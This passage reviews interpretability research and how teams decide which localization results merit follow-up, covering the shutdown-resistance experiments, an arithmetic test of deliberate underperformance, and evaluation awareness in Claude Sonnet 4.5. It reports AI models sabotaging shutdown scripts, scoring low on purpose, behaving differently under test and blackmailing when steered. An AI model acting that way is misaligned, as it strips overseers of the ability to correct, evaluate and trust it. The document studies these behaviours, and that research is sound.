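The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role, in layer 5. Its activation was higher for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", and it left most of the lookup unexplained.

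### Why the team stopped

Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. Their main explanation is that memorised facts have little structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so the network has to store each fact separately. Researchers can look for intermediate steps when a network follows a rule, but a lookup table may not have any. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found these no easier to interpret, even though they knew all the data.

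They also came to doubt that they needed the missing explanation. They recommended treating the early MLP blocks as a black box that turns a name into a representation of a person, and studying what later components do with that representation. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied factual recall at a higher level and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer. Knowing the stages of recall was also enough for Guo and colleagues to choose which MLP blocks to edit.

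One team's failure does not show that the lookup cannot be explained, and the researchers say they are nowhere near ruling out success. The five blocks have about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts were too few to determine what they all do. The researchers also had not tried sparse autoencoders, though they doubted these would help, because such tools describe what a layer represents, not how its weights compute it.

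Their experience suggests asking, before a study starts, whether the behaviour follows a rule that a person could state. Indirect object identification does, because the answer is the name that appears only once, but no such rule gives an athlete's sport from their name. A good time to stop a study is when the only remaining hypothesis is too vague for any feasible experiment to reject.

### Seven tests of an authority hint

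The athlete study found a solid location for the behaviour but no explanation of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt says that a Stanford professor believes a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but they did not find a solid location.

The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 398 questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. With the hint, it chose the professor's answer 112 times. In 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the hint, so the hint had plausibly changed its answer. For example, it said that a speech by Pope Urban II concerned pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when the professor favoured that option.

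To find where the hint acts, the researchers patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured how much of the original margin between the correct and hinted answers each patch restored, clipping this restoration score to between 0 and 1. They subtracted the average score for control questions, on which the hint had not changed the answer. A positive difference would suggest that a site matters more when the hint changes the answer.

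| Test | What the researchers did | More restoration than in controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Compared changed cases with similar unchanged ones | No |
| Answer position | Checked whether the position of the hinted option explains the effect | No |
| After the reasoning | Repeated that check after the model's written reasoning | No |
| Cross-fitted layers | Chose candidate layers using other cases | No |
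| Scan | Searched six layers and the last 24 token positions | Yes |
| Selected sites | Patched the sites from the scan together | No |
| Held-out test | Chose sites on some cases and tested them on others | No |

The scan covered 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls. The researchers compared 144 combinations of layer and position and selected the best ones using the same cases on which they measured them, so they could easily have found a positive difference by chance. Restoration was lower in the changed cases than in the controls both when they patched the selected sites together and when they tested on held-out cases.

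Li and colleagues do not conclude that the model has no compact mechanism for following the hint. One reason is that a negative result on their score could hide a real effect if the hint moved the margin by very different amounts in the two groups. Suppose the hint lowers the margin from 4 to −2 in a changed case, and from 4 to 3 in a control. A patch that raises both margins by 1.5 scores 1.5/6 = 0.25 in the changed case and 1.5/1 = 1.5 in the control, which the cap reduces to 1. The difference is −0.75, although the patch had the same effect on both margins.

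The scan also covered only the end of the input, after the model had written out its reasoning. If the hint acts mainly by changing what the model writes, most of its influence would come earlier, and patching there would miss it. Li and colleagues leave open whether the effect is distributed and depends on context, or whether their methods were too limited to find it.

A team can stop here without settling that question, because it has no site to study. The two follow-up tests showed that the scan gave no basis for trying to explain what the selected sites compute, and they took much less work than such an attempt would have. The team could reasonably try again with a wider range of token positions and with the raw change in margin as well as the capped score. A follow-up study would be worthwhile only if a site passed a held-out test.

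The researchers also did not need a mechanism to detect the changed answers. GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set when given the question, reasoning, final answer and answer key. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The test was easy because every changed case had the hinted answer and every control had the correct one. In ordinary use, a model might choose the hinted answer for other reasons, and the rule would misclassify that answer as caused by the hint.

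### Restoring a behaviour without explaining its failure

A patch can also have a large effect but do little to answer the original research question. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines why a model that has learned two skills separately often cannot use them together. Each skill was a block of 20 learned input vectors that made an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation, such as shifting a string of digits to the left. The skills generally worked well alone, but with both blocks in one prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88% to 100% when the model applied them in two separate calls.

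The researchers transplanted internal states from working runs into failing ones. Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, and in 18 of these the transplant also did better than one from a run with the wrong skill. Based on these numbers alone, a team might have started studying the transplanted sites.

Other interventions gave little support for that. A single fixed site for each model beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases on a logit-based measure. Ablating the selected readouts changed none of 32 cases, steering restored none, and no small group of attention heads met the researchers' criteria. The researchers conclude that a transplant can restore the behaviour without showing that the natural failure follows the same route. For example, a state from a working run may already contain the result of the first operation, so copying it in would skip the step that went wrong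 and leave the cause of the failure unknown.

A behavioural experiment was more informative. The researchers trained skills alongside particular partners until the pairs worked together, with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% in two models. They then replaced each partner with another block that had learned the same operation and scored at least 90% on its own. Median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. This suggests that a skill becomes compatible mainly with the particular blocks it trained with, rather than with any block that performs the same operation. The experiment did not require knowing where in the model the failure occurs.

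### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

A team can sometimes answer its question before it localizes anything. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation, which would be an obvious target for a mechanistic study. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and changing the prompt.

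In their version of the test, the model uses a command to request a series of maths problems and must submit all the answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the machine down. The model complies if it makes that request immediately, which leaves the task unfinished. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Rate of immediate compliance |
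|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the original instructions | 7% |
| Model told beforehand to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Model told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything the model did other than comply as a failure, including saving its work or submitting its answers early. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. In the second version, some failures were more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing the permission to run it.

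The model's written reasoning suggested what to change in the prompt. In every run of the second version where the model failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these runs, it had also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Written reasoning can misrepresent why a model acts as it does, so the changes to the prompt are the better evidence. They are also interventions, but on the model's input rather than its activations.

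Besides changing the order of priorities, the successful prompt told the model to keep requesting problems. This was added because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from this clarification. If so, confusion about the instructions would still be a better explanation than self-preservation, especially since the threat of being wiped made no difference.

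The same instructions eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, later repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini in Palisade's environment. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. If a model never bypasses the shutdown in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 runs, that upper limit falls to 0.3%.

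If the researchers had started with activation patching, they might well have found components that differ between runs in which the model complied and runs in which it resisted. Those components could have been comparing conflicting instructions, and a team expecting to find self-preservation could easily have mislabelled them.

### What the prompt result settles

Palisade's researchers have since run a much larger set of experiments, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, it was consistently higher when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers use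 to set a model's general behaviour, than when it was in the user's message.

This seems to contradict Google DeepMind's result, but the two teams worded their prompts differently. Google DeepMind tried clarified prompts from Palisade's earlier follow-up work in its own environment and found they also worked less well there. An instruction to allow shutdown does not necessarily tell the model what to do when shutdown conflicts with its task. Still, Google DeepMind tested its wording on only three models, so its success does not show that ambiguity explains the resistance of other models in Schlatter and colleagues' study, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5.

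Ambiguity may not explain even Gemini's behaviour. A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the experiment shows instrumental convergence, in which many different goals give an AI system reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. On this view, the model recognised that a shutdown would stop it finishing its task and acted to prevent that. A clear instruction can override that reasoning without removing it, and developers cannot write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

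A member of the team replied that the results show only a narrow form of this reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. The team member saw no additional evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation, though the experiment does not rule one out. The two largely agreed about what Gemini had done but disagreed about how worrying it is. The team member thought that if people can reliably set a model's goals and constraints in plain language, the worst risks become much easier to manage. The critic expected that each time a model receives a new goal, it will rediscover the value of avoiding shutdown.

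The prompt edits therefore explain well why Gemini resisted in this environment, and a follow-up study of its activations there would add little. They do not measure how strongly a model would hold to the same reasoning under other instructions. Google DeepMind considers the environment too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for self-preservation, so anyone looking for one would first need a better test.

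### The limits of cheaper methods

Changing the prompt is quick, but it can be hard to tell what the change did. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a post from March 2026, describes a test in which a file tells the model that scoring above 50% in arithmetic will prevent its deployment and lead to unlearning. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, though it could get nearly full marks. Two sets of edits meant to clarify what the user wanted reduced that share to 6.5% and 4.2%. With similar edits, o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero. The post attributes the poor scores entirely to confusion about what the user wanted.

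That conclusion is too strong. One set of edits lengthened the file and marked the passage about the consequences as something models should ignore, and the other moved the passage to the end of the file. R1 may have understood the task better, or it may just have paid less attention to the consequences. The companion post *Why Did My Model Do That?* says that changing the prompt and environment was the most effective way its authors found to check a hypothesis, but it acknowledges this difficulty. When a critic disputed the conclusion about o3, one of the authors conceded that they had worded it too strongly because they could not see the model's full reasoning.

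*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict how its behaviour will respond to changes in the prompt. An automated system found unexpected behaviours in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompts and measured how often each behaviour still occurred. Another model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None did better than a predictor that had only the transcript, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

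The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never whether one caused the other. This is a reason to doubt causal explanations based on reading activations. It is much weaker evidence against ablation and patching, which the experiment did not include.

Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of their behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that anyone able to run the model could get the right answer by making the edit. Investigators often want to know something that no edit reveals directly, such as whether a model believed it had permission to bypass a restriction. They may also be unable to write a prompt that changes only that belief. In those cases, a localization result could give them a place to intervene on the suspected belief without changing the instructions.

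## What audits find in published claims

A team deciding whether to start a follow-up study often knows the localization result only from a published paper. If the paper claims more than its experiments show, the team may set out to study a mechanism that nobody has established. Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often this could happen. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of individual claims with the methods behind them, and Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

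### From a patching effect to "the circuit"

Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6 of GPT-2 Small, one of the Name Movers in the indirect object circuit, to illustrate the problem. Patching in the head's activation from a prompt with the names swapped shifts the model's answer from one name towards the other. This supports the claim that intervening on head 9.6 changes the answer on the prompts tested. Calling the head "the mechanism" goes further, since it ignores the backup heads.

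The wording can become stronger in several ways, and each needs evidence that the patching experiment does not provide.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Patching this head changes the output" | The patching experiment |
| "This head moves the name to the output" | A test of the role, such as passing names through the head's weights |
| "The model needs this head" | Ablation on individual prompts, with backup heads taken into account |
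| "This is the circuit" | Tests that rule out other circuits |

A paper can move from the first row to the last in a few sentences without reporting another experiment. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page on an unsigned website about standards of evidence, calls the step from "this head is in the circuit" to naming the head's role the most common unnoticed overclaim in the field, but gives no count.

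Claiming to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour requires far more evidence than claiming to have found "a circuit". According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), one example is enough to show that a circuit of a given size suffices for a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit suffices requires ruling out every smaller one. In a network with 10 components, a researcher can show that a three-component circuit works by testing that circuit. To show that nothing smaller works, they must also test all 10 single components and all 45 pairs. To show that it is the only working circuit of its size, they must test the other 119 sets of three.

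### The wording of 186 claims

For a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026, to span the main interpretability methods. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read each paper, extracted 186 claims in total, and scored each claim's method and wording on Pearl's causal ladder. The method score is 1 for probing, 2 for ablation or patching, and 3 for tests of necessity or uniqueness. The wording score is 1 for phrases such as "predicts", 2 for "causally affects", and 3 for "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit".

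A claim has a gap if its wording score is higher than its method score. For example, the gap is one rung when a patching result is reported as the discovery of "the circuit", and two rungs when a probe result is reported as showing what the model "encodes".

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

The remaining claim was conceptual and had no method to score. Overall, 53.5% of the claims had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Of the five types of paper, the 16 on circuit discovery had the highest average rate per paper (0.64), and the seven on practical applications had the lowest (0.35). Papers on applications tended to describe how well a system performed, which gave them less reason to use words such as "computes".

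The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), even though abstracts have little space for qualifications. Readers will therefore find much the same wording in the discussion as in the abstract, and have to look at the experiment itself to see what it supports.

### How reliable the rate is

Language models did all the scoring. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples the models used, and had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

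Joshi and colleagues then had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, score the same 186 claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.66 for the method score and 0.56 for the wording score, which fell below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording score to 34.4% of the claims. Even high agreement would not have shown that the scores were right, because the models learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

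The automated rerun with Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, 11.6 points below the original figure. The first round was interactive, with human oversight and tools for looking up papers, while the rerun used one fixed prompt for each claim. The other six models ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and the average of all seven was about 51%. The rerun falls outside the original figure's 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%, which accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of scoring model. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the pilot if it is understood as a range from a third to two thirds.

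The rate also depends on the scoring rules. A hedge did not lower the score, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". A paper with "the circuit" in its abstract scored the same whether or not its later sections mentioned that other circuits may exist. The rate fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues removed the 12 gaps that depended only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb.

The scoring rules place the word "encodes" on the highest rung, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the lowest rung. A probing result described with that word therefore has a two-rung gap under the scoring rules and no gap under the checklist. Other researchers presumably use the word both ways too, so some of the 23 two-rung gaps may reflect only a difference in usage.

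Joshi and colleagues say that the rate is not evidence that the findings are wrong. One of their worked examples is a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods alone cannot establish that claim, yet several groups have independently replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether other teams had replicated each result, but they do not report a comparison of replication rates for claims with and without a gap. That comparison would be more useful than the rate itself for choosing which result to follow up.

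### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that must hold for their experiments to single out a mechanism, for instance that a patch does not activate a dormant route. One coder searched the abstracts and main text of ten papers, chosen to cover circuit discovery, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two, which clearly separated the score from the assumptions, were both critiques of existing methods.

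Lin and Liu acknowledge that these counts can't show how common the problem is, because they picked the papers deliberately. Some of their coding is also questionable. They record Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects as having no test that could count against its claim, although it includes completeness tests. They say it patched 10 heads, but its circuit has 26. They also fault it for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and colleagues published a year later. That objection is their main example of an assumption failing, but they do not discuss *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which disputes it.

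In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. Again, neither found a section on assumptions, but abstracts don't have sections, so this is almost no evidence about the full papers. The first ten papers remain the only evidence on that point. Even if they had been a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having such a section.

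Coding from abstracts also made it hard for the two people to agree.

| What the coders judged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it offers a test that could count against the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it uses a score in place of stated assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

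Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. On the second question, the coders would have agreed on about 42% of papers by chance. They agreed on 57%, a gain of 15 points out of a possible 58, so kappa was 0.26. Kappa between a second coder's new labels for that question and the settled labels was only 0.08.

Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that used a score in place of assumptions when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they did not. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the failures of patching has made its users more careful, but this is little more than a guess because it is based on so few papers, and only on their abstracts.

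Lin and Liu argue that the coders' disagreement over assumptions strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. That may be partly true, but coders would also disagree if the abstracts gave too little information or the coding rules were unclear. Someone would have to code the full texts to find out which it was. As of early October 2026, neither audit appears to have received a published reply or been replicated by another team.

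### Whether the reported results reproduce

A carefully worded claim can still rest on code that does not work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. The failures included missing packages, code that did not run and results that differed on a rerun. In one project, the rerun found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but its correlation with the full model's logits was 0.72, not the reported 0.66. The original project had measured the correlation on only some of the examples.

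This figure is not a failure rate for published papers, because people wrote only ten of the projects and an AI agent produced the other twenty. A project also had to pass in all three of the evaluator's runs, so a check that wrongly failed a sound project in 5% of runs would fail it about 14% of the time overall if the runs were independent. Still, the evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, along with 51 they had missed. It performed much worse when Bai and colleagues did not let it run the code. A team planning a follow-up study will need working code anyway, so it makes sense to rerun the original result first.

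### How wording affects a follow-up study

A team that reads a causal effect as an established mechanism has no apparent reason to test new prompts, look for backup components or check specificity, so it will go straight to explaining how the parts work together. For example, it might try to explain every connection in GPT-2 Small's greater-number circuit, including the half or so that Shi and colleagues could remove with little effect.

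Component names can mislead in the same way. A team that took the label "Negative Name Mover" as settled would have looked for an explanation of head 10.7 that involved names, and could have missed copy suppression.

Overstated claims can also discourage teams from studying a good subject by making it look finished. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Anyone who had accepted either of the first two explanations as complete would have seen no need for the third study.

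*Case Studies*, from the same unsigned website as *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, rates 13 well-known claims in the field. It gives its highest rating to only two, both about toy networks. It rates seven, including the indirect object circuit and copy suppression, as having strong causal evidence but identifiable gaps. *Design Principles*, another page on the site, says such results warrant follow-up. The ratings are one unnamed source's judgement, but they describe a kind of result that a paper's wording can make look either complete or not worth pursuing.

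Summaries by other people can also introduce errors. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* treats the 76.9% figure for head 10.7 as the share of cases in which copy suppression operates, and describes the other 23.1% as unexplained. In McDougall and colleagues' study, the figure is a share of the head's average effect, not of cases. A team relying on the summary could spend weeks looking for a group of prompts on which the head does something else, although the original study did not show that one exists.

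## How researchers decide what to study further

A localization result may not be worth months of further work, even if it reproduces and its paper words it carefully. A team also has to weigh what an explanation would be useful for, how likely the study is to produce one, and what else it could do with the time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) sets out one group's rules for making this choice and describes how a team at Anthropic makes it. Other researchers have proposed standards for the whole field, which mostly concern how much evidence a stronger claim requires.

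### Google DeepMind's rules

The Google DeepMind team spent years trying to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It gave up that goal because progress was disappointing, and it lists self-repair among the obstacles. It now chooses projects by whether they might help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

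Each project has a "North Star", which is an intermediate goal that matters for the intended outcome, and a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

In the main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop models behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that difference in a model that already shows it. The researchers had only a rough idea of how the model recognised tests, but they could use the direction without a follow-up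 study.

The team's second rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and to use more complicated methods only if these fail. It followed this rule when it stopped its study of shutdown resistance after editing the prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

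Google DeepMind reached this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. In hindsight, it learned little from these scores because nobody knew how small the error had to be. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on the features to handle new kinds of data better, but they mostly didn't. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, though they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere.

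The third rule limits open-ended exploration. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but should ask every few days whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm the finding and drop the approach if they can't find one. A team that wants to continue anyway should set a new time limit, but only once. Google DeepMind suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the same two-week check.

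Three projects that the team supervised show how the rules work in practice:

- One began with a task. Every example in a training set contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before they succeeded by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during training.
- Another began by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could do this too, but was bad at judging when. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.
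- The third was a study of hallucination that came across features which seemed to respond to whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent facts it didn't know, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

In the last two cases, the researchers found the task after making the discovery, which the rules allow. The task can be as simple as predicting an intervention's effect, but the effect must be on the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind considers it weak evidence when a feature has some causal effect and appears to represent evaluation awareness, and stronger evidence when steering with a direction made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail.

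Before starting a follow-up study, a team with a localization result can ask what a correct explanation would let them predict about the model's behaviour that the location alone would not. Merullo and colleagues made such a prediction about how to correct GPT-2 Medium's mistakes.

Under these rules, much of the work that established the field would face a higher standard. Google DeepMind recommends exploring in settings that resemble future systems, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception. It does not count toy models, GPT-2 Small or models deliberately trained to misbehave among these settings, and expects projects that use them to have a more convincing goal and task. A study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small would have had to meet this standard.

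The evidence for the rules is the judgement of an experienced group, illustrated by projects that went well. The team calls several of its accounts "stylised" and does not say how many projects it dropped after two weeks or how many of those might have succeeded.

### How a team at Anthropic works

According to Google DeepMind's summary, Lindsey contrasted his team's approach with these rules. His team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many kinds of experiment until it works out what is happening. The team uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end, but doesn't find them very helpful before then and is wary of focusing on them too much.

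One of Lindsey's projects started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them a specific task, which was to test whether holding the model at a high value along this direction would make it harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they noticed the direction.

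The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also began as curiosity. Although it is the leading example of a proxy task, no proxy task guided it at the start. The researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Google DeepMind points out that the blackmail rate would have been the wrong target, because the purpose was to measure misalignment, not to produce it. Suppressing the model's mentions of being tested was not a sufficient target either, because several directions did this without increasing blackmail.

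Google DeepMind and Lindsey's team agree that a finding needs an objective check, but differ over how early to choose one. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's team has reason to explore more freely, because the team is often among the first to examine a new frontier model and has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Google DeepMind doubts that many other researchers are in that position.

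### How much an explanation has to cover

Some of these arguments are older than the 2025 rules. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant asked that a line of research have either a way to test its progress, preferably on a useful task, or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful.

The researchers then disagreed about how complete an explanation has to be. A sceptic argued that explaining 50% of a model's performance is far too little and that the standard for a large model should be about 99%, because a small, weak model already achieves most of a strong model's improvement over a crude baseline. Suppose a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older model has a loss of 2.1, and a newer, more dangerous model has a loss of 2. The older model achieves (7 − 2.1) / (7 − 2) = 98% of the newer model's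 improvement, so an explanation that covers 97% of that improvement could leave out everything that makes the newer model dangerous.

Another participant doubted that any explanation could reach 99%, because models contain many messy rules of thumb and ablation itself disturbs them. The participant also thought stronger models differ from weaker ones mainly in a few crucial places, so explaining those places could be valuable even if the explanation covered little of the model's overall performance.

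Both arguments are reasons not to choose what to study by the share of average performance that an explanation accounts for. If the important differences are rare, a team should measure how well its explanation works in the cases where they occur. One project of this kind in the dialogue is to explain how a large model does something that a small one does badly, then use the explanation to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance.

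### Objections to proxy tasks

A proxy task can become easier to satisfy than the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but fail against a model that deceived strategically. The team recommends continuing to look for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task if it no longer serves its purpose.

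*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that otherwise supports the new approach, objects that this does not tell researchers how to notice when the task has stopped tracking the goal. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the Sonnet 4.5 result. If the direction for evaluation awareness also contained a concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't believe this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. A reasonable check is to build directions in the same way from prompts unrelated to evaluation, subtract those, and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

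*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability takes extra effort but has to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model. If researchers continue only the projects that outperform those methods, the essay argues, they will keep whatever improved a score and lose the work that produced understanding.

Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Predictions from a proposed mechanism can also test understanding. If a single direction controls refusal, for instance, ablating it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Such a test is good as long as the prediction depends on the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did as well without reading activations as with them, so a correct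 prediction is not always evidence of mechanistic understanding.

A more basic objection is that nobody can foresee which discoveries will matter. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of neural networks, which people once mocked as a dead end.

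Google DeepMind concedes that the most important findings may come from undirected work, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It wants part of the field to continue such work, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. The two-week limit also applies to each approach, so a team can try several on the same hard problem. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. A third argued that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries people, and so is not a safe guide to what is good to discover.

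Newton and Darwin are also remembered because their work succeeded, so they don't show how often undirected work leads nowhere. But the objection is right that the rules have a weakness. They are good at stopping projects that would never produce anything useful, though they will sometimes stop one whose value nobody could have described after two weeks. A researcher can accept this objection and still want early evidence that a mechanism is real, because being curious about an artifact doesn't make it more likely to lead to a great discovery.

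### Proposed standards of evidence

Four proposals published in 2026 address whether a mechanism is real. Each identifies gaps in the evidence that a team should know about before starting a long study, though none was written mainly to help a team choose its next project.

The least demanding standard comes from the August 2026 survey that separated three notions of localization. Under it, researchers should state the knowledge or skill in question, the prompts that test it, which notion of localization they mean, the units they used, how many units they allowed and how they counted them, and how they made the measurement. The counting matters because 5% of a model's attention heads and 5% of its neurons are not comparable amounts. To claim that a region is an especially good place to edit, researchers must also compare it with other regions using the same kind of edit and the same budget.

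Lin and Liu ask for more in their disclosure norm, which they want the main machine learning conferences to add to their submission checklists. It has five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it names the strategy that is supposed to identify that cause.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
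4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The assumptions depend on the method. Someone who studies a feature from a sparse autoencoder assumes, among other things, that the model really uses the feature and that it would not split into smaller ones in a larger autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others, in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Before spending months on one feature, a team could train a second autoencoder of a different size and see whether the feature appears again.

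Papers could satisfy the norm with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish boilerplate from real assumptions and tests. That may be hard, since Lin and Liu's own coders often disagreed about whether an abstract had stated its assumptions.

Li and colleagues propose that every claim about overseeing a model through its written reasoning carry a licensing statement. The statement gives the property claimed, the material examined (from internal activations to a polished explanation for users), and the chain of links between the evidence and the claim. The researchers mark each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed, and say how someone could test the assumed ones. The conclusion is licensed if all the links are supported, not licensed if any is unsupported, and conditionally licensed if some are assumed and none is unsupported.

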